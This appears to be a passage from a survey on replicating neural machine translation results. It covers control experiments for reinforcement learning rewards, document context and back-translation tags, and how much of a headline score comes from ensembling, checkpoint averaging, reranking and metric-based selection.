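In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) applied reinforcement learning to a trained German–English Transformer, and its score on newstest2014 rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72. The gain was therefore almost the same (0.41 points instead of 0.42) when the reward carried no information about translation quality.

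A constant reward can still change the model, even though its effect on the update is exactly zero when averaged over all the words the model could draw. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90%. In nine draws out of ten, that word comes up and becomes slightly more probable. In the tenth, another word comes up, and the first word loses as much probability as it gained in the other nine. But training visits each context only a handful of times, so in most contexts the preferred word becomes more probable and the draw that would correct this never happens. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect, because probability concentrates on words the model already preferred. They suspected that this effect, rather than learning from the reward, had raised BLEU.

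They also doubted that the method could correct serious mistakes. In simulations, it made the correct word the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if that word had started in second place. When the real translation model's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the constant-reward test in another toolkit with two German–English models. They first trained one model on TED talks and the other on WMT data, then applied reinforcement learning to both using TED talks, so the WMT model had to adapt to a new kind of text. The table gives averages over three runs on a TED test set.

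| Further training | Model trained on TED talks | Model trained on WMT data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, which compares five translations | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on the TED translations | | 29.38 |

The constant reward produced no gain in either case, even though it made the WMT-trained model peakier than the BLEU reward did. This is strong evidence that peakiness alone doesn't raise BLEU. A reward that is never negative can only reinforce translations, so subtracting a running average helps by letting the model learn to avoid those that score below average.

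Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that Choshen and colleagues got their result because their model had already learned nearly all it could from its training data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's own gains on familiar text were also small, at most 0.56 points. That explanation accounts for the small gain Choshen and colleagues got with a real reward, but not for the 0.41 points they got with a meaningless one. The two teams used different data, code and ways of calculating the reward, and nobody seems to have established which difference mattered.

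The experiments support using reinforcement learning to adapt a model to new material, but give little reason to use it on the kind of material the model was trained on. Even in the new domain, reinforcement learning gained 6.7 points, while simply training on human translations of the TED talks gained 9.0. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had used those same translations to calculate the rewards.

Reinforcement learning also tends to help less on stronger baselines. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that it rarely improved on strong recent systems that already used additional monolingual text. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, found a similar pattern when they trained the multilingual model NLLB-200 with rewards from automatic quality estimators. On chrF++, a score based mainly on overlapping characters,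 their larger model gained 5.03 points for Traditional Chinese, from a baseline of 14.47, while their smaller model gained 0.10 for Arabic, from a baseline of 54.72. Swahili was an exception, gaining about two points despite having the strongest baseline of the 13 languages.

Their method, group relative policy optimisation, is now common for training language models. It generates several translations of each sentence and subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward. A constant reward makes this difference zero, so it has no effect on training and the old control is useless. A replicator would instead have to shuffle the rewards among the translations in each group, which would keep the same values but stop them from depending on quality.

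### Document translation with the wrong context

Most of the systems discussed so far translate each sentence on its own, although the right translation can depend on the sentences around it. The German word for "it", for example, depends on the gender of a noun that may be in the previous sentence. Researchers therefore built models with a second encoder that reads the preceding text, and reported higher BLEU scores.

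Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, rebuilt two common designs and trained each in three versions. One read the real previous sentence, another read words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the last read the same fixed sentence every time. They trained every version at two dropout rates. These are the gains for the design in which the decoder consults both encoders directly:

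| | Chinese–English | French–English | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, dropout 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 |
| Real context | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Random words | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Fixed sentence | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Baseline, dropout 0.3 | 19.7 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| Real context | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Random words | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
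| Fixed sentence | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

Random words helped about as much as real context. Across both designs, the average gain at the lower dropout rate was 0.73 points with real context and 0.79 with random words. At the higher rate, the gains were 0.38 and 0.45, respectively. In all four language pairs, raising the sentence-level model's dropout rate also improved its score more than adding real context had. Much of the apparent benefit of context therefore came from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

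Li and colleagues also switched off the second encoder after training. The English–German models that had learned with real context scored the same or slightly higher without it. Li and colleagues concluded that the second encoder acts mainly as a source of noise, which prevents overfitting in the same way as dropout. To test this, they removed the second encoder and added random numbers to the output of the main encoder. The simpler model equalled or beat the one with context in all four language pairs, and combining context with noise brought no further gain. The benefit of the noise shrank with larger training sets.

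Noise may not fully explain the gain. A fixed sentence adds little noise, yet it helped nearly as much as random words. All three versions also added parameters to a trained sentence-level model and trained it further, which could account for some of the gain. The experiment shows convincingly that real context did not cause the higher BLEU scores, but it gives weaker evidence about what did.

BLEU is also a poor measure for this question, because very few words in a test set depend on the previous sentence. Appicharla, Gain and Pal (2023), in *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, trained similar models and tested how well they translated pronouns. Models trained with random sentences as context could still do well. But they also analysed the network's internal values and found that the second encoder carried usable information about the surrounding text. Mixing real and random context generally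 worked best. These findings are more favourable to the original idea than the BLEU results, but they hardly show that a model needs real context to score well.

Language models can take in a whole document without a second encoder, but the same doubts apply to them. According to *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024), the models that translated best lost only a little quality when random tokens replaced the context. None of the models was trained specifically to use context, and the context was replaced only during translation, so the experiment measures how much the models rely on context rather than the source of a training gain.

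### Back-translation: noise or a label?

Back-translation turns text in one language into additional training pairs. To improve an English-to-German system, researchers translate German news articles into English with a German-to-English system, then train on the resulting English sentences paired with the original German ones.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* that making the artificial English worse helps. They compared ordinary beam search with sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability. They also tried adding noise to the beam-search output by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler and shuffling the rest by up to three places. Adding 24 million back-translations made with ordinary beam search raised the average score over newstest2013 to newstest2017 from 31.0 to 31.8. With noise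 it rose to 33.4, and with sampling to 33.5.

They explained that beam search produces monotonous sentences, while noise and sampling expose the model to more variety and so provide a "richer training signal". As evidence, they measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts text poorly. It was 72 for beam-search back-translations, 500 for sampled ones and 2,824 for noised ones. Human text scored 75, so by this measure the beam-search back-translations resembled real English far more than the sampled and noised ones, which worked better.

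Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected a much simpler explanation, that noise helps the model recognise which training examples are artificial and treat them differently. If so, a label should work just as well. They left the back-translations without noise and put a special marker in front of each one. The table gives average scores over newstest2013 to newstest2018.

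| English–German training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.05 |
| Real pairs and plain back-translations | 33.12 |
| Real pairs and noised back-translations | 34.70 |
| Real pairs and tagged back-translations | 34.83 |
| Real pairs and back-translations with both noise and tags | 34.52 |
| Noise in all the data, real and artificial | 32.07 |
| The same, with tags on the back-translations | 33.53 |

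On the five test sets that Edunov and colleagues averaged, adding noise improved plain back-translation by 1.42 points in the replication, compared with 1.65 in the original paper, so 86% of the gain survived a change of codebase. David Grangier worked on both papers, so the replication was not fully independent.

The explanation that noise helps by adding variety held up much worse. A tag marking the back-translations helped as much as the noise, and using both added nothing. In the last two rows of the table, Caswell and colleagues added noise to the real sentences too, so it no longer showed which examples were artificial. The score fell a point below that of plain back-translation, though noise should still have helped if variety were the cause. Tagging the back-translations then restored 1.46 points, nearly the 1.58 that noise had originally gained. When they trained only on back-translations,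 which left nothing to tell apart, noise lowered the score by 0.9.

Tagging the back-translated pairs helps the model distinguish them from real ones, which matters because machine translations contain patterns it shouldn't learn. In the back-translated pairs, 11.4% of the target words also appeared in the source, compared with 5.9% in real pairs. When Caswell and colleagues added the tag to the test sentences, the trained model copied more source words and its score fell by 2.9 BLEU points on average.

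Under this explanation, the tag should also work better than noise when real data is scarce, because noise damages the input and the system has little to learn from. English–Romanian has only about 600,000 real pairs, and noise lowered the score there from 32.6 to 32.0, while the tag raised it to 33.0. Someone who accepted the original account and added noise to this dataset would have made the system worse.

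Caswell and colleagues ran these controls on noise, so their results leave open why sampling works. Edunov and colleagues used sampling for their record score of 35.0 on newstest2014. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that sampling produces unnatural sentences partly because label smoothing gives unlikely words too much probability. Restricting the choice to likelier words, or turning off label smoothing, improved on unrestricted sampling. The resulting sentences should be more natural and harder to recognise as artificial, so sampling probably doesn't help only by marking sentences as artificial. But Edunov and colleagues had found that restricting the choice to ten words reduced the gain, so the evidence conflicts.

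### The tag in other hands

*Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) tested the tag in a different toolkit, with smaller Transformers trained on similar amounts of data. Averaged over the eight English–German test sets that both papers report, the tag improved on plain back-translation by 2.7 BLEU points, compared with 1.5 in the original paper. Over a system with no back-translation, the tagged version gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 originally. The replicated gain is therefore about 176% or 67% of the original, depending on the baseline. Plain back-translation lowered the score by 1.2 points in the replication, so part of the tag's 2.7-point gain only reversed that loss.

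Marie and colleagues also scored test sentences originally written in the source language separately from those produced by human translators. On newstest2014, plain back-translation lowered the English–German score by 3.3 points for original text and raised it by 2.7 for translated text. With the tag, the scores rose by 0.2 and 4.2 points. Back-translation trains a system on translated input, so the system gets better at handling such input, and about half of the English side of newstest2014 is translated text. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) offers a related interpretation, that the tag mainly marks pairs whose target side is original text.

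Marie and colleagues found that with only 200,000 real sentence pairs, back-translation helped both kinds of text and the tag made little difference. This doesn't quite contradict the Romanian result, where the tag beat plain back-translation by only 0.4 points, on a dataset three times larger.

The loss on original text may also be partly an artefact of BLEU. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2020), which shares three authors with the noise paper, professional translators judged that back-translation improved translations of both kinds of text.

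### Prompts that imitate a human translator

The same kind of control works for language models, where the gain is often credited to a sentence in the prompt. In 2024, Briakou and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on WMT's test data with a four-step prompt. The model analyses the difficulties of the source text, drafts a translation, refines it and proofreads it.

In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) compared the step-by-step method with a version that skips the analysis and asks for a translation and then, up to three times, for a better one. They tested both on eight language pairs with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, and scored the results mainly with COMET. Analysing the text first improved the draft marginally at best. With GPT-4o-mini, asking once for a better translation consistently scored higher than the step-by-step method's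 refined translation, and took two requests in total instead of three. Most of the gain came from revising, with or without an analysis to guide it.

The researchers also checked whether the models had ignored the analysis. They asked GPT-4o to compare translations made with and without it and to identify which differences followed from it. The analysis clearly changed the wording, but translations that got worse reflected it about as often as those that improved.

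### How to build a control

A control has to match the full method in everything except the ingredient being tested. Li and colleagues fed the second encoder random words in place of context, which kept the extra parameters and extra training the same. Removing the encoder would have changed all three at once. When the ingredient is a prompt, the control should allow the model as many attempts as the full method does.

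The test also needs a setting where the ingredient should matter. Choshen and colleagues had a gain of only 0.42 points to explain, so even a useful reward could have made little measurable difference. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's comparison on unfamiliar text was more informative. For methods that use document context, a pronoun test is more likely than BLEU to show a benefit. If the full method and the control still tie under favourable conditions, that is strong evidence against the explanation.

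A tie doesn't prove any particular alternative explanation, which needs its own control. Peakiness was a reasonable explanation for the constant-reward result until Kiegeland and Kreutzer produced a very peaky model with no gain. The label explanation for noised back-translation has stronger support because Caswell and colleagues tested it in two ways. They supplied the label without the noise, and they kept the noise but removed the information it carried.

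A control usually requires one more training run for each setting, and ideally several with different random seeds. With it, a replicator can report whether the gain returned and how much of it depended on the published idea. If the control does just as well, the technique may still be worth using, though often in a simpler form, such as a tag instead of scrambled sentences or a higher dropout rate instead of a second encoder.

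## How much of a headline score comes from ensembling and reranking?

Ensembling and reranking often account for more than half of what a competition system gains over its own baseline. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (Sennrich, Birch and colleagues) reports the effect of each step in building the university's 2017 competition entry, across 12 translation directions. BLEU on the 2017 test sets rose by an average of 3.1 points from a plain recurrent network to the finished system. About a third of that came from improving the network, half from ensembling and 15% from reranking. Researchers can add both procedures to almost any trained model, so a headline score that includes them shows little about a new method unless the baseline uses them too.

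### Averaging the predictions of several models

An ensemble translates with several models at once. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system averages them. With M models:

P(word) = (P₁(word) + P₂(word) + … + P_M(word)) ÷ M

After each choice, all the models continue from the same partial translation.

Suppose three models translate "bank" into German in a sentence about money. Two of them slightly prefer "Ufer", a river bank, giving it probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, while both give "Bank" 0.40. The third gives "Ufer" 0.20 and "Bank" 0.70. The averages are 0.38 for "Ufer" and 0.50 for "Bank", so the ensemble picks the right word even though two of the three models would have picked the wrong one. An ensemble of M models requires M training runs and about M times as much computation for every translation.

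Denkowski and Neubig gained 2.3 to 2.9 points in five language pairs by ensembling three independently trained models, though the two largest gains shrink to 2.5 points against a better single model.

Sennrich and colleagues compared ensembles of independently trained models, usually three or four, with ensembles of several snapshots from one training run, which take less compute to train. The table gives the gains on the 2017 test sets.

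| Step | Average gain | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation and a deeper network | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Snapshot ensemble, over the single deep model | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Independent ensemble, over the single deep model | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Reranking, over the independent ensemble | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Independent training more than doubled the benefit, presumably because snapshots of one model tend to share its mistakes.

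Ensembling seems to help less when the single models are stronger, as with the techniques whose gains shrank on better baselines. In Stahlberg, de Gispert and Byrne (2018), *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18*, adding a second model of the same kind gained 0.8 points for recurrent networks and 0.7 for convolutional ones, averaged over ten combinations of test set and direction. The gains were only 0.4 and 0.3 for two versions of the Transformer. The standard Transformer's English–German score on newstest2015 fell by 0.1.

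The Cambridge team then combined different architectures. They added weighted logarithms of the two Transformers' probabilities, so a word was unlikely to appear if either model gave it a probability near zero. For each of the other systems, the team used its list of candidate translations to estimate how likely every sequence of up to four words was, and gave a bonus to words that completed a likely sequence.

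The full combination raised the English–German score on newstest2017 to 31.7, from 31.1 for the best single model. The 31.7 is slightly inflated because the team chose the weights on the same test set. The gain on newstest2014 was 0.4. Half of the newstest2017 gain came from adding an older phrase-based system that scored only 20.0 by itself, so a weak system can evidently help if its mistakes are different enough.

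### Averaging checkpoints

Checkpoint averaging combines the weights of a model instead of its predictions. If θ₁ to θ_K are the complete sets of weights that the model had at K points in training, the final model uses

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) ÷ K

Averaging checkpoints produces a single network that translates at normal speed. The checkpoints have to come from the same training run, because separately trained networks can encode the same knowledge in different weights, and averaging them would normally produce a network that translates poorly.

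Gao, Herold and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Checkpoint Averaging for Neural Machine Translation*, found that averaging checkpoints gave a small but reliable improvement in six language pairs. Alternatives to a plain average, such as giving better checkpoints more weight or learning the weights from development data, did not help much more. Across many mixtures of three checkpoints, the score hardly changed unless one checkpoint dominated. Including too many early, poorly trained checkpoints lowered the score.

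The gain from averaging checkpoints overlaps with the gain from ensembling them. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) reports that ensembling the last four checkpoints generally added up to two BLEU points, and that averaging the weights of the last eight gave similar quality without the ensemble's loss of speed. The Cambridge team had averaged 40 checkpoints for each of their models, which may be another reason ensembling added so little.

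According to *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), averaging eight checkpoints takes about five minutes. Within a year of WMT's 2017 competition, one Transformer trained this way scored higher than the best English–Czech entry. Several of the 2017 entries used ensembles, reranking or back-translation, but the Transformer's better architecture more than made up for using none of them.

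Because checkpoint averaging takes so little compute, authors may mention it only in passing. Some teams leave averaging out, as Chen and colleagues did when they rebuilt the Transformer. A replicator should therefore check whether the original authors averaged checkpoints for both the baseline and the new system, or only for the new system.

### Choosing among finished translations

Beam search can return a list of candidate translations instead of only the most probable one. A reranker scores every candidate on the list and picks the winner. For a source sentence x and a candidate y, the usual formula is a weighted sum:

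score(y) = λ₁f₁(x, y) + λ₂f₂(x, y) + λ₃f₃(x, y) + …

The features f are mostly scores from other models. Developers search for the weights λ that give the highest BLEU on a development set.

A reranking feature often comes from a right-to-left model, which generates the translation from the last word to the first. An ordinary model can't revise an early mistake, so errors tend to pile up towards the end of the sentence. In a right-to-left model they tend to pile up towards the start, so a candidate that scores well under both models is more likely to be sound throughout.

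The Edinburgh team typically used four right-to-left models to rerank the ensemble's 50 best candidates. From English into German, this added 1.1 points on newstest2016 and nothing on newstest2017. The team had gained about one point on average with the same method the year before, and attributed the decline to stronger single models. At Cambridge, Stahlberg and colleagues got no improvement from reranking with a right-to-left model.

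Noisy-channel reranking uses a model that translates in the opposite direction. It rests on Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) ÷ P(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the reranker can ignore it. P(x | y), the channel model, measures how easily the source sentence could be recovered from the candidate. P(y) comes from a language model and measures how natural the candidate is as a sentence. In practice, developers also keep the original model's score:

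score(y) = log P(y | x) + λ₁ log P(x | y) + λ₂ log P(y)

*Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Ng and colleagues, 2019) compares noisy channel reranking with its main alternatives on newstest2017. Each reranker chose from 50 candidates, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

| | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
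| Single model | 34.5 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| Ensemble of two | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Right-to-left model | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Right-to-left and language models | +2.3 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| Channel model | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Language model | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Channel and language models | +3.2 | +2.1 | +1.2 |

Using the channel and language models together raises the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. A language model alone can rank a fluent sentence highly even if it leaves out part of the source, and the channel model penalises such omissions.

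Some of the improvement probably comes from extra data. The language models were trained on 193 million English or 260 million German news sentences, while the baseline seems to have been trained only on translated sentence pairs. Back-translation could also have used that text, so a fairer test adds the reranker to a system that already uses back-translation. In Facebook's results below, the reranker still improves such a system, but by less.

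The candidate list often contains a much better translation than the one the reranker picks. In Xu and Carpuat (2018), *The University of Maryland's Chinese-English Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT18*, the reranker scored about 25.4 BLEU from Chinese into English whether it had 10, 30 or 100 candidates. Xu and Carpuat also calculated the score of a perfect reranker, which would see the reference and always pick the candidate with the highest BLEU.

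| Candidates | Actual reranker | Choosing by BLEU against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.37 | 28.72 |
| 30 | 25.41 | 30.44 |
| 100 | 25.40 | 33.05 |

No real system could reach the scores in the last column, and they are partly due to luck, because some candidates happen to use the reference translator's wording without being better translations. The 7.65-point difference with 100 candidates measures how far a score can rise when a system selects its output using the same metric it will be scored on.

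### Dividing a headline gain

Suppose a paper proposes a new training method, applies it to four models, ensembles them and reranks the output. The final system scores 30.0, compared with 27.0 for the single model the authors used as a baseline. A careful replicator would want all six scores in this invented example:

| | Baseline | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 27.0 | 27.5 | +0.5 |
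| Ensemble of four | 28.7 | 29.0 | +0.3 |
| Ensemble with reranking | 29.8 | 30.0 | +0.2 |

In the new method's column, the headline gain of 3.0 points consists of 0.5 from the method (17%), 1.5 from the ensemble (50%) and 1.0 from the reranker (33%). In the baseline column, ensembling and reranking alone add almost 3.0 points, so the method adds only 0.2 points to the full system, compared with 0.5 to a single model.

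The mismatch also distorts the share of the gain that survives replication. If another team finds a gain of 0.4 with single models, that is 80% of the original single-model gain but only 13% of the headline gain.

Comparing a single new model with an ensemble of older ones understates the new model's gain. The big Transformer, for example, beat a single convolutional network by 3.2 points but an ensemble of them by only 2.0.

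Many competition papers give the intermediate scores needed to calculate this, though their summaries can be misleading. The abstract of Xu and Carpuat's paper reports gains of 1.4 and 3.97 points over a Transformer baseline "using ensembling and reranking", but the results tables also include back-translation.

| Step | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 24.00 | 34.50 |
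| Back-translation | +0.12 | +2.19 |
| Ensemble of three | +0.64 | +1.59 |
| Reranking, with a longer candidate list | +0.65 | +0.19 |
| Total gain | +1.41 | +3.97 |

Ensembling and reranking supplied 91% of the smaller gain but only 45% of the larger one. Xu and Carpuat suspected that the training data explained the difference. Most of it seemed to be English text translated into Chinese, so artificial pairs with original Chinese text added more new information in one direction than in the other.

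### Facebook's winning system and its reconstruction

*Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (Ng, Yee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team built Facebook's English–German entry, which came first in WMT's 2019 human evaluation. The team started with a big Transformer, removed badly matched sentence pairs, widened the network's inner layers and added back-translated news. They then fine-tuned the models, training them a little further on news translations that included old WMT test sets. Finally, they combined the models in an ensemble and applied noisy-channel reranking to its 50 best candidates.

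A year later, a team at Google rebuilt the system in a different codebase (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*). They followed the same sequence of steps but cleaned the data with another method and kept the standard network size. The table compares the two teams' results on newstest2018.

| Step | Facebook's original | Google's reconstruction |
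|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.40 | 46.0 |
| Data cleaning (and wider layers in the original) | +0.88 | +0.1 |
| Back-translation | +0.38 | +1.1 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.95 | +0.5 |
| Ensemble | +1.66 | +2.1 |
| Reranking | +1.36 | +0.9 |
| Total gain | +5.23 | +4.7 |

In an independent replication, 90% of the total gain survived. Ensembling and reranking together added 3.0 points in both the original and the replication. The other steps added 2.2 points in the original and 1.7 in the replication, and their individual effects varied much more.

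The reranking gain in the table is less reliable than it appears. Freitag and colleagues used 23 features, far more than the original team, and chose the weights on newstest2018 itself, whereas the original team used the 2014 and 2016 sets. On a newstest2019 set with the same mixture of original and translated input, reranking added only 0.3 points in the reconstruction, while the ensemble still added 1.9.

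The gains from ensembling and reranking also depend on the translation direction. Across the four directions in which Facebook competed, ensembling added 0.4 to 1.7 points and reranking added 0.9 to 1.5.

In their abstract, Ng and colleagues report a 4.5-point improvement over Facebook's entry from the year before. That comparison is fairer than one with a single model, because the earlier entry was also an ensemble. They believed that larger models, more back-translation and reranking produced most of the improvement. On newstest2018, reranking accounts for 30% of the improvement, but widening the layers lowered the score by 0.15 points and back-translation added only 0.38. On newstest2017, widening the layers added 0.37 points and back-translation added 2.47.

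Facebook kept the same final steps in later years. *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (Tran, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) reports an average gain of 2.0 points over the previous year's winners with a system that combined multilingual models, fine-tuning, an ensemble and noisy-channel reranking. Because that figure compares whole systems, the gain can't be credited to the multilingual models alone.

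### Ensembles and the wording of the reference

Freitag and colleagues rebuilt the Facebook system to test whether each step would still look useful when scored against a different kind of reference. Human translators often stay close to the word order and phrasing of the source, and a system can raise its BLEU score by doing the same. So the team also scored each version against a reference that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible without changing the meaning. Very few of a system's word sequences match such a text, so the scores are much lower and small differences matter more.

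The table shows results for the official newstest2019 test, where all the input was originally written in English. The second ordinary reference is an independent human translation of the same text.

| Step | Official reference | Second ordinary reference | Paraphrased official reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.9 | 32.2 | 12.1 |
| Data cleaning | +1.4 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Back-translation | −2.9 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
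| Fine-tuning | +1.7 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| Ensemble | +2.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Reranking | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Total gain | +4.1 | +4.5 | +1.3 |

Ensembling and reranking supply 3.9 of the 4.1 points gained against the official reference, but they lower the score by 0.2 points against the paraphrased reference. There, the single fine-tuned model scores best until the paraphrase-tuned reranker described below is added. Even switching from one ordinary reference translation to another reduces the ensemble's contribution from 2.5 points to 0.5. So another team can replicate the gain well in its own code, yet the gain can still depend heavily on whose translation the organisers used as the reference.

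Freitag and colleagues suspect that averaging favours common, predictable language because those are the words all the models agree on. The BLEU-tuned system earned its extra points partly from stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" ("He said that").

They also built a system to score well on paraphrased references. It left out the ensemble and reranked the fine-tuned model's candidates with weights chosen for that purpose. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the BLEU-tuned system wrote "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", a literal rendering that makes no sense in German. The paraphrase-tuned system wrote "Morgen ist alles anders" ("Tomorrow everything is different"). The paraphrase-tuned system's BLEU score was 5.2 points lower, but professional linguists rated the quality of its translations 4.72 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.27 for the BLEU-tuned system.

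That result is a reason not to tune a system to BLEU, but it isn't direct evidence that ensembles make translations worse. The two systems differed in both the ensemble and the tuning of the reranker, and the linguists did not rate the steps separately. The evidence against the ensemble itself is a drop of 0.3 points on paraphrased references, which became 0.4 when the team used a paraphrase of the second translation.

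### Microsoft's Chinese–English system

In some systems, training methods contribute far more than combination. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, described a Microsoft system that became famous for its disputed claim to match professional translators. It used several training methods in addition to ordinary back-translation:

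- Dual learning trains Chinese–English and English–Chinese models together. One model translates a sentence, and its reward depends on how well the other can recover the original.
- A deliberation network has two decoders. The first writes a draft, and the second writes the final translation with the whole draft in view.
- Agreement regularisation trains left-to-right and right-to-left models to give similar probabilities to the same translations.
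- Joint training lets models for the two directions produce back-translations for each other over several rounds, so that both the models and the artificial data improve.

The scores are for WMT's 2017 test set. Every model, including the baseline, used the average of its last 20 checkpoints.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 24.20 |
| With back-translation | 25.57 |
| With back-translation and dual learning | 26.51 |
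| The same, with a deliberation network | 27.40 |
| With back-translation, agreement regularisation and joint training | 27.38 |
| Larger network with back-translation and 35 million extra sentence pairs | 27.67 |
| Combination of nine systems | 28.46 |

The combination reranked eight candidates from each of the nine systems. Its features included a right-to-left model, an English–Chinese model, a language model and several measures of how close the candidate's meaning was to the source's. It scored 0.79 points higher than the best of the nine systems, which is 19% of the total gain of 4.26. In Facebook's English–German system, ensembling and reranking accounted for 58% of the total gain.

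The deliberation system's score reflects reranking as well as training. The system used both of its decoders to choose among candidates, and without that step its score fell from 27.40 to 27.20. The single model still beat the winner of the 2017 competition, an ensemble that had scored 26.40. Comparing a single model with an ensemble understated the improvement in this case.

When Hassan and colleagues combined systems, variety mattered more than the number of systems. Combining three models trained on filtered extra data gained only 0.17 points over the best of the three, while combining three variants of the dual-learning system, which differed more in design, gained 0.72.

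Xu and Carpuat's Maryland system is a partial rebuild inspired by Microsoft's, designed to use fewer components and less computation. Its Transformer baseline scored 24.0, almost the same as Microsoft's 24.2, but back-translation added 0.12 points, compared with 1.37 for Microsoft. Ensembling and reranking then added 1.29, bringing the final score to 25.41, about three points below Microsoft's.

Xu and Carpuat left out dual learning, deliberation networks, agreement regularisation and joint training, so they didn't test the 1.8 points that the best combination of these methods had added to back-translation. Their result therefore doesn't show that most of Microsoft's gain disappeared in replication. Both teams added between seven and eight million sentences, so the weak result for back-translation suggests that its benefit depended on the choice of text or other details of the method.

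### When a learned metric picks the translation

Developers now often choose among candidates with a learned metric such as COMET or MetricX. The simpler method uses a quality estimator, a metric that needs no reference, and picks the candidate with the highest predicted quality. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the other candidates as stand-ins for the missing reference. For N candidates, it picks the y with the highest value of

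(metric(y, y₁) + metric(y, y₂) + … + metric(y, y_N)) ÷ N

Either method tends to inflate the score on the metric used to choose the translation. A metric's score is the translation's true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. Suppose one candidate has a true quality of 80 and scores 80, while another has a true quality of 75 and scores 83. The system picks the second, which scores three points higher but is five points worse.

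Evaluating the result with a different metric doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because learned metrics are often trained on similar human ratings and can make the same errors. In the example, a second metric that overrated the worse candidate by six points would also score it higher.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) used human ratings to compare translations chosen with metrics against greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. In four cases where a single metric guided the choice, including Chinese–English translations chosen with MetricX, people rated the output significantly worse than the greedy output. Other learned metrics scored the same output significantly better. In one example, two metrics gave the higher score to a translation that wrongly described an item as out of stock.

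People preferred translations chosen with a combination of metrics to those produced by greedy decoding. Some earlier studies also found an improvement with a single metric, so using just one doesn't always fail. But an automatic score can't show whether it has worked in a particular case.

If only the new system selects its output with a metric, the resulting score inflation adds directly to the reported gain, whereas an unusual BLEU setting affects both systems in much the same way. A replicator needs to give the baseline the same candidates and selection method. Even then, only human ratings can show whether the selection improved the translations.

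When the WMT organisers released automatic results for the 2025 competition, they warned that the scores might favour systems that use quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They based the official ranking on human evaluation.

Some teams have since replaced learned metrics with large language models. In this year's entry from the University of Amsterdam, for example, language models vote on pairs of candidates. Wu and colleagues found that, on the 2025 test data, this selected clearly better translations than scoring each candidate separately.

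Researchers are also starting to grade translations with language models. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, argues that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human ratings. It therefore uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade translations of the 2026 test set for accuracy and fluency. If one team selects its output with a language model and another grades it with a similar one, the score could be inflated in the same way, although neither of these reports tests for this.

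For the 2026 competition, WMT planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except obvious outliers, rather than use automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. An inflated automatic score would then no longer help one system take another's place in the human evaluation.

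## How far do random seeds and training details move the score?

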